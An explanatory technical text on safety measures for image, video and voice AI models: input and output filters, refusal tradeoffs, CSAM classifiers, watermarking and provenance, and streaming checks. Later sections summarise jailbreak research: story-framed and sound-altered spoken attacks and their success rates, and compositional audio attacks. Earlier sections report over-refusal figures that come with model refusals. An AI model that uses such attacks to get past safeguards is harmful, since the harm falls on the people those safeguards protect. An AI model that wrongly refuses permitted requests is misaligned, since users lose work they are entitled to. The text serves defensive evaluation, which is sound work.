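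LLaVA has no image output to withhold. If an adapter-based assistant relies on a separate image generator, its developer can release the assistant without the generator. The released assistant then cannot generate images unless a user attaches a public generator. BAGEL falls between these cases because it has a separate set of weights for generating images. Leaving those weights out would remove more than Meta's restriction did, since a user would have to train replacements.

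A developer can also block one combination of input and output. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, it did not let users edit uploaded photorealistic images of children, but they could still request new pictures of children, subject to its other rules.

To enforce this, OpenAI needed a classifier that recognises children in uploads. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it found 97% of the 1,113 realistic images of children, and 80% of its "child" labels were correct. It missed about 33 images of children and wrongly labelled about 270 others. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some young-looking adults could not edit photographs of themselves.

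### Refusal by the model

OpenAI describes GPT-4o's image generation as part of the model, but the chat model starts it through a tool call, as it would a separate program. The chat model can refuse in text before any image is generated. An adapter-based assistant connected to a generator can do the same, and so can Chameleon, which can begin a text answer instead of an image.

OpenAI measured what the chat model's refusals added to two filters outside the model. One filter checks the request after the tool call, and the other checks the finished picture. OpenAI built an automated test from thousands of conversations by external testers. Adding the refusals to the filters raised the share of cases without unsafe output from 0.955 to 0.971, but lowered the share without a wrong refusal from 0.941 to 0.856.

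Subtracting each score from 1 and multiplying by 1,000 gives the number of failures per thousand cases. The table includes OpenAI's other two test sets and one subject from the human testing.

| Test set | Unsafe outputs, filters alone | Unsafe outputs, refusals added | Wrong refusals, filters alone | Wrong refusals, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 45 | 29 | 59 | 144 |
| Automated attacks | 31 | 25 | 101 | 170 |
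| Realistic prompts | 71 | 68 | 4 | 7 |
| Human testers: violent, abusive or hateful images | 86 | 48 | 83 | 205 |

In the human testers' conversations, refusing requests prevented 16 unsafe outputs per thousand cases and produced 85 wrong refusals per thousand. That is about five wrong refusals for each unsafe output prevented, if both rates cover equal numbers of requests. On a real service, allowed requests greatly outnumber forbidden ones. With a hundred allowed requests for each forbidden one, the same rates would mean about 530 wrong refusals for each unsafe output prevented.

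Wrong refusals seem to be much less of a problem for ordinary users, with only three more per thousand on the realistic prompts. Testers trying to break a system probably write many requests close to the limit of what is allowed, where mistakes are most likely. But refusals also prevented only three unsafe outputs per thousand on the realistic prompts.

The tradeoff also depends on the subject. For violent, abusive or hateful images, refusals nearly halved the number of unsafe outputs, but about one in five allowed requests failed. An operator might accept that failure rate for graphic photographs but not for comic-book battles, which OpenAI's rules generally allow.

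These conversions are approximate. OpenAI reports one score of 0.999 on 25 examples, but a single failure would lower a pass/fail score to 0.96, so the automatic grader may give partial scores.

A model can also respond to a harmful request by drawing something safe. ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has a "thinking" mode that reasons and can search the web before drawing. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), the company trained this mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures. On prompts written to produce forbidden images, 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary "instant" mode. Both rates were measured before filters removed any pictures.

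### Checking requests before generation

A filter on the user's text and images works with either design because it acts before an encoder or tokenizer processes them. The filter can be another company's service. For example, the moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) accepts text and images and returns a score for each kind of harm. An operator could place it in front of LLaVA or BAGEL without changing either model.

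Images 2.0 runs classifiers on the request and then a second check with a separate model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model. This model reads text and images and is trained to reason about content rules. OpenAI calls the first step "upstream refusals", although classifiers make the decision. A refusal from ChatGPT is therefore not evidence that the image model itself would refuse.

By September 2026, OpenAI had added a check to Images 2.5 that examines uploaded images and instructions together for malicious edits. For example, a user might upload a politician's portrait and ask for an image of them in a hospital bed, to spread a false story about their health.

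Many companies first check uploads for known illegal images. In hash matching, software computes a short digital fingerprint of an image and compares it with fingerprints of images that people have already identified. The video-generation company Runway scans all user-provided content this way and uses a classifier to find abuse images not yet identified, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*.

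Input filters offer less protection against images optimized to weaken a model's refusals. Such an image may show nothing forbidden, so a filter that classifies it correctly will let it through. The accompanying text may still reveal the harmful request, as it would have in the tests on Chameleon. If it doesn't, the operator has to catch the model's harmful output.

### Checking the finished picture

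An output filter checks the finished picture, so it doesn't have to predict what the model will draw, and it works with any model design. Images 2.0 also uses the safety reasoning model to check outputs, and OpenAI measured how many forbidden pictures each check would catch. A grader model labelled which pictures broke the rules, using the consensus of ten judgements.

| Result | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
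|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the check on the picture | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by the check on the request | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Of these, missed by both | 27 pictures | 58 pictures |
| Missed pictures as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

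The check on the picture caught more forbidden pictures than the check on the request, but the two complement each other. In instant mode, the picture check missed 12.7% of the forbidden pictures and the request check missed 22.8%. If their mistakes were unrelated, $0.127\times0.228\approx 2.9\%$ of the forbidden pictures, or about 20, would get past both checks. The actual number was 27, so the checks mostly failed on different pictures.

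The filters look worse in thinking mode, yet the final result is almost the same. The share of unsafe pictures that reach a user is

$$P(\text{shown})=P(\text{breaks the rules})\times P(\text{missed}\mid\text{breaks the rules})$$

This is $0.220\times0.039$ for instant mode and $0.067\times0.125$ for thinking mode, both just under 1%. Thinking mode probably turns the most obvious requests into safe pictures, which leaves the filters with harder cases. A filter's catch rate therefore can't be compared between two models unless the pictures it checks are similar.

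The March 2025 document gave a rate of wrong refusals, but the Images 2.0 and 2.5 cards do not, so readers can't tell whether the newer filters block legitimate work more often.

#### Results by subject

OpenAI tested two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, and ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts for comparison. Unsafe pictures would have reached the user for 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0. The rate for Images 2.0 was 0.87% in its own card, so rates from different cards aren't directly comparable.

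The next table shows how Sunburst's results differed by subject. The last column gives the older model's rate.

| Subject | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe picture shown, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
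| Help with wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |

The improvement on sexual content may be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, where an unsafe picture got past the safeguards for four prompts with Images 2.0 and one with Sunburst. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant.

Protection against sexual pictures depends almost entirely on blocking, since only a tenth of the prompts for them led to a safe picture. Among requests that didn't end in a safe picture, the filters stopped about 99% of the sexual ones but only about 78% of those for help with wrongdoing. The lower rate for wrongdoing fits the low refusal rates in FVH-Bench, whose harmful pictures often look like ordinary documents.

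OpenAI wrote its test prompts to provoke violations, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users see unsafe pictures. The rates still matter because people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's services, according to its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one picture in 10,000 came from a prompt like those in the test, and 1.09% of those pictures were unsafe and got through, about 4,400 unsafe pictures would reach users every week.

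Images 2.6, released on 4 November 2026, also makes short GIF animations. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a new system card for it, covering its safety evaluations and safeguards. Safeguards for animations need to check the sequence as well as single frames.

#### Text inside pictures

A picture can contain written instructions, which a filter that checks only the model's text output will miss. OpenAI asked Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous biological substances. An expert judged a few accurate enough to possibly help. OpenAI therefore wrote a version of its biological safety rules for images and applied it to all inputs and outputs. On 772 test images, the monitor enforcing these rules performed about as well as OpenAI's text monitor.

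For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted tests designed for language models. The image model had to write its reasoning and answer inside a picture, and OpenAI graded only the answer. Neither version of the model reached the company's threshold for high biological or cyber capability, but OpenAI kept the stricter biological safeguards. This testing method would suit any model that outputs images, including Chameleon-style models that generate the text in a picture one image token at a time.

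#### Checking before the picture is complete

If a model generates image codes in order, the operator can check a picture before it is finished. If the codes run row by row, the operator can decode the first 512 of Chameleon's 1,024 codes and look at the top half of the picture. Stopping a harmful picture there saves half of the generation time. The harmful part may be in the lower half, though, so the operator still has to check the finished picture. Early checks mainly save computation, but a service that shows users the picture as it forms also needs them for safety.

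### Detecting images of child abuse

Hash matching can't detect a newly generated picture because no one has recorded its fingerprint. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes using hash matching to find known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in uploads and a classifier from the nonprofit Thorn to find possible new material. Thorn's classifier also checked images generated by GPT-4o.

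Some developers train classifiers for new child sexual abuse material on real abuse images, under legal supervision. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. This avoids handling illegal images but can miss abuse when the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit, as Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains.

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier of the first kind. It had trained and tested the classifier with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States. The classifier also indicates whether an image may be AI-generated. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about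 the same number of abusive ones.

If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. Precision, the share of flagged images that show abuse, would rise from 10% to about 19%. This matches OpenAI's estimate that, with the new tool, flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. Reviewers would also see far fewer false alarms, but how many remain depends on the old tool's actual precision, which the comparison doesn't give.

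Three early users of the classifier reported different measures, so their figures can't be combined into one estimate of reliability. Reviewers at the company fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is a measure of precision. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, but that rate depends partly on the company's rules for bans. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases with drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is a measure of recall (the share of harmful items found).

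Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal detected 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups. It therefore missed images of Black children about two and a half to four times as often. They credit OpenAI with publishing the gap and note that other developers' classifiers may have similar, undisclosed gaps.

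An operator should measure missed images separately for each group, since an overall average can hide a high miss rate in one group. Lowering the alarm threshold would find more abuse but also send more innocent images to reviewers.

OpenAI offers the classifier free to approved organisations. These organisations must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). The classifier works on images from any source, so it can protect a service built on LLaVA, Chameleon or a separate generator.

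### Watermarks and provenance data

Marks of origin can help people recognise a harmful picture as AI-generated, but they don't stop it. One kind is provenance data, a signed record attached to the file. It usually follows the C2PA standard, which lets software check who made the file and how. The signature makes the record hard to forge, but anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot. Another kind is a watermark, a pattern hidden in the picture itself.

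OpenAI attached C2PA records to GPT-4o's images in March 2025. It later added its own invisible watermark for Images 2.0 and Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark for Images 2.5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* lists SynthID and C2PA for videos made in the Gemini app, Google Flow or YouTube.

Operators can add a C2PA provenance record or a pixel watermark to images from any generator. If a model generates images as tokens, developers can also use the kind of watermark they use for text.

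#### Marking the choice of codes

Before the model picks each code, a program uses a secret key and the previous code to split the list of codes into two halves, "green" and "red". It then slightly raises the probabilities of the green codes. Viewers can't see this preference in the picture, but someone with the key can turn the picture back into codes, rebuild the lists and count how many codes are green.

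An unmarked picture with $T$ codes should have about $T/2$ green ones. The detector computes how far the count $G$ lies above that, in standard deviations:

$$z=\frac{G-T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

A Chameleon picture has $T=1024$ codes, so the expected number of green codes in an unmarked picture is 512, with a standard deviation of 16. A marked picture with 700 green codes has $z=(700-512)/16\approx 11.8$. Only about 3 in 100,000 unmarked pictures would exceed even $z=4$, so a score of 11.8 is strong evidence of a watermark.

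Text usually keeps its tokens when someone copies it, but a picture may not keep its codes. The decoder turns the codes into pixels, and the detector has to run the tokenizer's encoder on those pixels and round each resulting vector to the nearest code. If a vector lies close to the border between two codes, a tiny change can produce a different code. Some codes can change even if nobody edits the picture, because the decoder and encoder don't reverse each other exactly. Saving the picture as a JPEG changes more of them. Cropping a few pixels from the left edge moves the whole grid, so each square covers a different part of the picture.

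Each changed code does double damage, because it also determines the lists for the next code. Suppose each code has an 80% chance of surviving. Both members of a neighbouring pair then survive 64% of the time, and the other positions are green about half the time by chance. The expected count is

$$0.64\times700+0.36\times512\approx 632$$

and $z$ falls to 7.5, which is still clear. If only 40% of the codes survive, 16% of the pairs do, the expected count is about 542 and $z$ is 1.9. That is too low to call the picture marked.

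A developer could reduce the damage by training the tokenizer to return the same codes after common edits, much as Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained theirs to resist attacks. The developer could also put codes with similar vectors on the same list, green or red, so that swapping one for its neighbour leaves the count unchanged. The lists would then have to avoid noticeably favouring particular colours or textures.

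Watermarking that favours "green" codes during generation doesn't suit BAGEL, which doesn't choose codes to make images, but a similar method could mark LLaVA's text. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy of Chameleon can leave out the step that favours green codes. Operators can also leave out pixel watermarks and C2PA records if they are the ones who add them after generation.

The absence of a mark identifying an image as generated proves very little. An unmarked image could be a photograph, a generated image that lost its mark, or the output of a model that never added one. A mark also doesn't protect the person shown in a fake nude image, who is harmed even if everyone knows the image is fake.

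### Streamed video

A service that sends a finished clip can check all of it first. If it streams video as the model generates it, the viewer may see a harmful scene before a check ends. Gemini Omni isn't known to stream video this way, but its safety tests are relevant to any video service. Google DeepMind lists automated and human evaluations during development, attacks by specialists outside the development team, automated attacks, and reviews before release. Its product page gives no failure rates for these tests, so the results can't be compared with OpenAI's figures for still images.

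Suppose a monitor examines a stream in pieces of $w$ seconds and needs $c$ seconds for each. If the service holds the video back by $b$ seconds before showing it, a harmful scene that starts at the beginning of a piece can be visible for up to

$$\max(0,\;w+c-b)$$

seconds before the service stops it. With two-second pieces and a one-second check, the viewer sees up to three seconds of it if there is no delay and none if the service waits three seconds. For a film clip, three seconds is a small price. For a live video conversation, it would make the product awkward to use.

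A delay helps only if the monitor can recognise the harm in a single piece of the output. Some harm shows only over a longer sequence, as in the fake bribe clip, so the monitor needs to check each new piece against earlier frames and the user's requests. It can then stop the rest of the clip, but it can't take back what the viewer has already seen or recorded.

False alarms also accumulate over a stream. If the monitor wrongly flags one piece in a thousand, independently of the others, a ten-minute stream of 300 pieces has a $1-0.999^{300}\approx 26\%$ chance of at least one wrong interruption. Requiring stronger evidence before stopping a stream would reduce these interruptions, but the monitor would miss more harmful scenes. It may be better to pause or blur the video at the first alarm while a slower, more accurate model checks it.

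The generator's design affects how much delay a complete safety check adds. A model that emits video codes frame by frame, as Emu3 can, produces early frames before it has generated the later ones. The operator can show the early frames immediately, but without knowing exactly how the clip will end. A generator that refines a whole clip together finishes all its frames at about the same time. This leaves less opportunity for streaming, so a complete check adds little delay for the viewer.

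Google DeepMind says that each edit in Gemini Omni builds on the previous one, so the operator should check both the latest instruction and the complete result after every edit. Gemini Omni can make low-resolution drafts, which an operator could check before using more computing time on the full version. The full version would still need to be checked, since it may differ from the draft.

Provenance marks also need to work on parts of a stream. A service can't sign a whole file until the file is finished, so it would have to sign each segment. It would also need a watermark that a detector can find in a short excerpt.

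### What depends on the design

The table compares LLaVA's design with that of Chameleon when Chameleon's image output is switched on. The last column covers the case where someone has downloaded the weights and runs the model without the original operator.

| Safeguard | LLaVA | Chameleon with image output | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Only data added to the pretrained parts | All training data | Remains, but further training can undo it |
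| Withholding pictures | Not needed | Operator blocks image codes | Fails |
| Trained refusal | Before a text answer | Before a text answer or a picture | Remains, but users can remove it |
| Check on text and uploads | Works | Works | User can leave it out |
| Check on output | Text | Text, partial pictures and finished pictures | User can leave it out |
| Watermark in the image codes | Not applicable | Works, but edits can damage it | User can leave it out |
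| Pixel watermark or signed record | Only with an attached generator | Works | User can leave it out |

Filters on requests and finished pictures, hash matching, pixel watermarks and signed records can be used with any model that handles the relevant kind of data. Blocking image codes, inspecting a picture code by code and embedding a watermark through the choice of codes all require a model that generates codes. Janus-Pro does this without being an early-fusion model. A probe at Chameleon's end-of-image token depends more on how the model was trained than these other safeguards do.

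For a hosted service, the outside filters matter more than this choice of design. They brought the two modes of Images 2.0 to nearly the same final rate of unsafe pictures, though one mode had produced more than three times as many before filtering. A developer who publishes weights can't rely on such filters. If OpenAI released both modes without them, the rates on its test prompts would be 22.0% and 6.7%, and users could still try to train away the safer behaviour.

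## Safeguarding speech input and output

Most safety filters for voice assistants work on text. In a pipeline, separate models transcribe the user's speech, write a reply and read it aloud, so the filter can use text that already exists. A direct-audio model takes in sound and produces sound. Its operator has to make a transcript for the filter, and that transcript may differ from the model's interpretation of the audio.

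ChatGPT has used both designs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) describes the original voice feature as a chain of three models that responded slowly and could lose information at each handover. Advanced Voice Mode, which began with GPT-4o, handled audio in a single model but had to wait for the user to stop speaking. GPT-Live, the default since July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time.

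A direct-audio model does not have to be early-fusion. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) describes Freeze-Omni, which adds full-duplex speech to a frozen language model, and LLaMA-Omni 2, which joins a language model to a speech encoder and a speech decoder. For a text filter, it matters whether the model works from a transcript, not whether it learned speech and text together.

### One phone call through each design

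Suppose a caller asks a bank's voice assistant to transfer money while someone else whispers instructions in the background.

In a pipeline, the recogniser first turns the call into text. A filter can read the same words that the language model will receive, including any the recogniser gets wrong. The language model then writes its reply, which the filter can read before it is turned into sound. The synthesiser speaks the reply in a voice the operator chose. It never receives the caller's voice, so it cannot imitate the caller.

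In a direct-audio model, sound enters the backbone as codes or continuous vectors, which a text filter can't process. The operator can run a speech recogniser alongside the model to produce a transcript for the filter, but the model doesn't use that transcript. If the recogniser misses whispered words that the model picks up, the filter approves a different request from the one the model answers. The reply is also sound, so the filter needs a second transcript. Because the model generates the voice as well as the words, it can drift into another voice, including the caller's.

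Some direct-audio models supply text themselves. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), GPT-Live-1 gives developers transcripts and the text of its responses. With Qwen's omni models, operators can filter the Thinker's text. Either way, the text may not match the audio exactly. Operators can look for mismatches by running an independent speech recogniser on a sample of calls.

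Even a perfect transcript leaves out information that matters for safety.

| Missing from a transcript | Effect in a pipeline | Effect in a direct-audio model |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of voice | The language model can miss distress or a threat behind harmless words | The model can respond to tone, but a text filter can't check how |
| Identity of the speaker | The language model can't recognise anyone by voice | The model may identify the speaker or guess personal traits |
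| Background sound | Most of it never reaches the language model | The model may act on a noise or a second voice |
| Voice of the reply | The synthesiser fixes it | The model may imitate the user or someone else |

With either design, an operator can add classifiers that analyse the sound itself. A direct-audio model needs them more, because more of its behaviour depends on sound.

### What OpenAI tested in GPT-4o

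OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o was the first detailed account of these risks in a widely used product. In rare cases during testing, the model imitated the user's voice without being asked. In one recording, it exclaimed "No!" and then continued in a voice like the tester's.

OpenAI allowed only preset voices, which it had created with actors, and used the chosen voice in all its audio examples during the later stage of training. It also built a classifier that checks the voice as the model generates speech and blocks the output if it doesn't match the chosen one. OpenAI tested the classifier on other preset voices, on clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and on human recordings. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation (a recall of 1.0) in both English and other languages, with a precision of 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. Despite the similar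 figures, OpenAI warned that its moderation could wrongly block conversations in languages other than English.

Precision depends heavily on how common the wrong voices are. If half of the test conversations contained a wrong voice, a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.96 would mean about 4 false alarms per 100 normal conversations. If only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a wrong voice, the same classifier would raise about 42 false alarms for each correct alarm. An operator therefore needs to know the false-alarm rate on normal conversations before letting such a classifier end them.

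OpenAI also trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify people by their voices. The released version correctly refused 98% of these requests, up from 83% in an early version. The model was still supposed to name the source of a famous quotation, whoever read it aloud, and the released version did so 83% of the time, up from 70%.

OpenAI distinguished between personal traits that can't be inferred from a voice, such as intelligence, and those that might be, such as accent. The model was supposed to refuse to guess the first kind and give a cautious answer about the second. Its accuracy at this rose from 0.60 to 0.84, so about one response in six was still wrong. In a pipeline, the language model can guess such traits only from the speaker's words.

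#### Did refusals carry over to speech?

To compare refusals in text and speech, OpenAI converted its existing text safety tests into synthetic speech. It then scored a transcript of each spoken reply.

| Measure | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that were not unsafe | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Responses that were not wrong refusals | 0.89 | 0.91 |

GPT-4o refused harmful requests in speech almost as reliably as in text, whereas LLaVA answered many harmful requests once an image came with them. OpenAI attributes GPT-4o's result to safety training on text, but it also trained the model on audio examples, so the result doesn't show how well text training alone would have worked.

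The test is also limited because it uses synthetic speech, which is clearer than most phone calls, and scores transcripts, which can't reveal a threatening tone. OpenAI found no difference in safety behaviour across 27 English voices from many countries. But it saw anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes, poor sound quality and interruptions made the model less safe.

OpenAI's outside filter had the same limitation because it ran the company's text moderation model on transcripts of the user's speech and the reply. Transcripts don't capture music, so OpenAI built separate filters to block it.

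Some testers worried that false claims would be more persuasive in an emotional voice. In a study of more than 3,800 people, OpenAI found that GPT-4o's audio clips shifted political opinions 78% as much as human recordings did, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. The voice did not seem unusually persuasive in either comparison, though voice models have since become much more natural.

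### What changed with GPT-Live

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes tests based on how people use voice. One set uses recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and the other uses synthetic speech designed to cover difficult cases. The table compares the larger of the two GPT-Live models with Advanced Voice Mode (AVM), and higher scores are better.

| Subject | User recordings, AVM | User recordings, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech, AVM | Synthetic speech, GPT-Live-1 |
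|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The size of the improvement is hard to judge because OpenAI built the first set around cases that AVM had handled badly. Any model with different weaknesses would tend to score better than AVM on such a set. OpenAI also aimed the synthetic set at its existing models' weak points. The scores don't estimate how often either model fails in ordinary use.

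GPT-Live-1 may still have problems with emotional reliance. On user recordings, it scored lower than AVM in this category, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI notes that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous than its synthetic prompts, with users who keep pushing the model towards unsafe answers. The better synthetic score for emotional reliance, 0.91, may therefore not reflect how the model behaves over weeks of conversation.

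Testers also attacked GPT-Live with no outside filters in place. Their attacks included impersonation, speaker identification, childlike voices and distorted audio. OpenAI reports that the model already complied with its rules on voice cloning and impersonation in early tests, but gives no rates. The card gives no figures comparable to the precision and recall reported for GPT-4o's voice classifier, so outsiders can't tell whether that protection has improved.

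OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to supported GPT-Live audio at the end of July, but a watermark doesn't protect a person who hears a fake voice on a live call.

#### A text model behind the voice

GPT-Live passes harder questions to a text model and speaks the result. This brings back part of the pipeline, because a filter can check the text model's answer before the voice model receives it. OpenAI says that delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it, and it ran the GPT-Live safety tests with delegation enabled.

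If developers choose a different text model, including one from another company, the published scores no longer describe the system they run. Short exchanges may never reach the text model, so developers need to test the voice model alone as well as the combination.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, a newer voice model, GPT-Live-1.1, has powered voice for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers since 15 October and became available to developers on 20 November. OpenAI has published a separate system card for it, so the July scores are not the right ones to cite for this model.

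### Attacks carried by sound

An attacker can change the words of a spoken request, the way it sounds, or both, but a pipeline passes on only the words.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) compares several kinds of attack on ten open models. Plainly spoken harmful requests succeeded 7.1% of the time, and wrapping the request in a story raised the rate to 37.6%. Two attacks changed only the sound of the request. One succeeded 45.8% of the time, the highest rate of any attack, and the other succeeded 22.3% of the time. Both are "best of N" methods, which try several versions of a request, so the extra attempts probably explain part of their success.

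If the recogniser in a pipeline transcribes altered speech correctly, the language model receives the same plain request as it would from unaltered speech, so altering the sound doesn't help the attack. Transcription keeps the words of a story, so it doesn't protect against attacks that use one.

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which plain spoken harmful questions had an average attack success rate of 69% against open audio models, far above 7.1%. Differences in the models, requests and judges may all contribute to the gap. The paper also cites an attack that used spoken fiction against GPT-4o and succeeded more than 70% of the time. This is compatible with OpenAI's near-perfect refusal scores, which came from existing safety tests read aloud, not from an attack designed for speech.

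#### The same attack as text and as speech

*Now You Hear Me* (2026) comes closest to comparing the two designs. It tests models on a story-based attack, given as text and then as speech. The text version approximates what a pipeline's language model would receive from a perfect speech recogniser.

| Model | Set of harmful requests | Success as text | Success as speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | AdvBench | 44.4% | 57.9% |
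| GPT-4o Realtime | JailbreakBench | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MaliciousInstruct | 73.0% | 86.0% |

The attack succeeded more often with speech on both commercial models. On Qwen2.5-Omni it succeeded slightly less often, though still more than 70% of the time. The researchers attribute the drop to instability in how the model processes speech. If so, Qwen2.5-Omni processed some of the attacks badly rather than being better at refusing them.

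A pipeline built on GPT-4o would have avoided the extra 13 to 27 percentage points in attack success, but without a filter, at least 40% of the attacks would still have worked, so the text column matters as much as the difference.

#### Mixing speech with other audio

Attacks can also combine several pieces of audio whose meaning depends on how they fit together. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Mitigation with SALMONN-Guard* (2025) introduces SACRED-Bench, a benchmark of such attacks. Its attacks succeeded 65.4% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 81.5% on Qwen3-Omni, compared with 13.4% and 8.9% for an older method that inserts speech into a recording.

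A model can therefore resist one family of audio attacks and fail badly against another. Google and Alibaba have since released newer models, so these rates are useful for deciding what to test, not for judging current products. They also don't show how a pipeline would perform. Its speech recogniser might drop part of the audio mixture, which would break the attack, or transcribe the harmful request clearly, which would let a text filter catch it.

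#### Guards that listen

A guard can analyse the sound instead of a transcript. SALMONN-Guard does this, and it reduced the success rate of the speech-insertion attack to 0% and that of a speech-editing attack to 3%. An operator would also need to know how often it blocks harmless calls.

The ten-model study illustrates why one defence may not be enough. The VoiceShield guard lowered the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 16.5%, but it did much less against attacks on the sound. Another defence cut the success rate of the strongest sound attack from 45.8% to 9.8% and that of a weaker one from 22.3% to 2.2%. The two defences work differently and reduce usefulness by different amounts.

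### Checking speech before the user hears it

People expect a spoken reply almost at once. GPT-4o took 320 milliseconds on average to respond to audio, about as long as a person takes in conversation. If a filter waits for the whole answer, the delay makes the assistant seem broken. A filter that checks during playback may act only after the user has heard something harmful, and the same problem arises with streamed video.

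*SentGuard* (2026) describes a compromise for text streams, in which a filter checks each sentence while the language model writes the next and releases only sentences that pass. Checking every token would be faster, but the filter's decisions become unstable when it judges fragments. *FreoStream* (2026) likewise warns that a filter can block a harmless answer because it has seen only the beginning. For example, "The quickest way to hurt yourself" sounds alarming until the sentence ends with "is to lift a heavy box with a bent back".

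Sentence-by-sentence checking suits a pipeline well because a language model writes much faster than anyone speaks. Let $g$ be the time needed to generate a sentence, $c$ the time needed to check it, and $t$ the time the previous sentence takes to play. If generation starts when the previous sentence starts playing, the user hears a silence of

$$\max(0,\;g+c-t)$$

before the new sentence. For the first sentence, $t=0$.

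*Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports 9.8 milliseconds per token for a small Llama 3 model. At that speed, a 12-word sentence of about 16 tokens would take 0.16 seconds to write and nearly 5 seconds to say. If checking each sentence takes 0.1 seconds, the first sentence starts about a quarter of a second late. Every later sentence of similar length is checked while the previous one is still playing, so it adds no silence. Speech recognition and synthesis add some further delay.

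If a direct-audio model generates speech only as fast as it plays, a filter that waits for a complete sentence would delay the first sentence by about 5 seconds. If the model generated audio four times as fast, the delay would still be about 1.3 seconds, plus transcription time. Direct-audio models that write text first, such as Qwen's, can avoid most of this delay when the filter checks the words, but not when it checks the voice.

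Full-duplex conversation leaves even less time to check speech before the user hears it. GPT-Live's next words may depend on whether the user laughs, objects or starts talking, so it may have to discard speech generated far ahead. OpenAI's safeguards therefore work during the conversation. When they detect a possible problem, they can steer or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or end the call.

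None of these steps can take back what the user has already heard. Stopping a long explanation of how to do something dangerous after one sentence still prevents most of the harm. The limitation matters more for a cruel remark to someone in crisis, and for an imitated voice, because a classifier must process some of the audio before it can recognise a mismatch in the voice.

### Are separate speech components safer?

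A pipeline makes filtering easier and also provides some protections that don't depend on a filter working. Its language model can't identify a caller by voice or respond to acoustic changes that leave the transcript unchanged, and a synthesiser with a fixed voice can't imitate the caller. These protections depend on the components, so an operator who installs a synthesiser that can clone voices from a short recording loses the protection against imitation.

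A pipeline's advantage against harmful words is mostly in filtering. Its language model is still just as easy to fool with a written story. GPT-4o refused plain spoken requests no less often than written ones, so there was no loss of refusals for a pipeline to prevent. But a pipeline allows time to check the reply before it is spoken, and it ensures that the filter has read the words the model will say.

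Transcribing speech before passing it to the model can also be less safe for some users. A transcript of "I'm fine" is the same whether the speaker is cheerful or crying, and the pipeline may discard the sound of another person threatening them. A direct-audio model could detect these cues, though it might still respond poorly.

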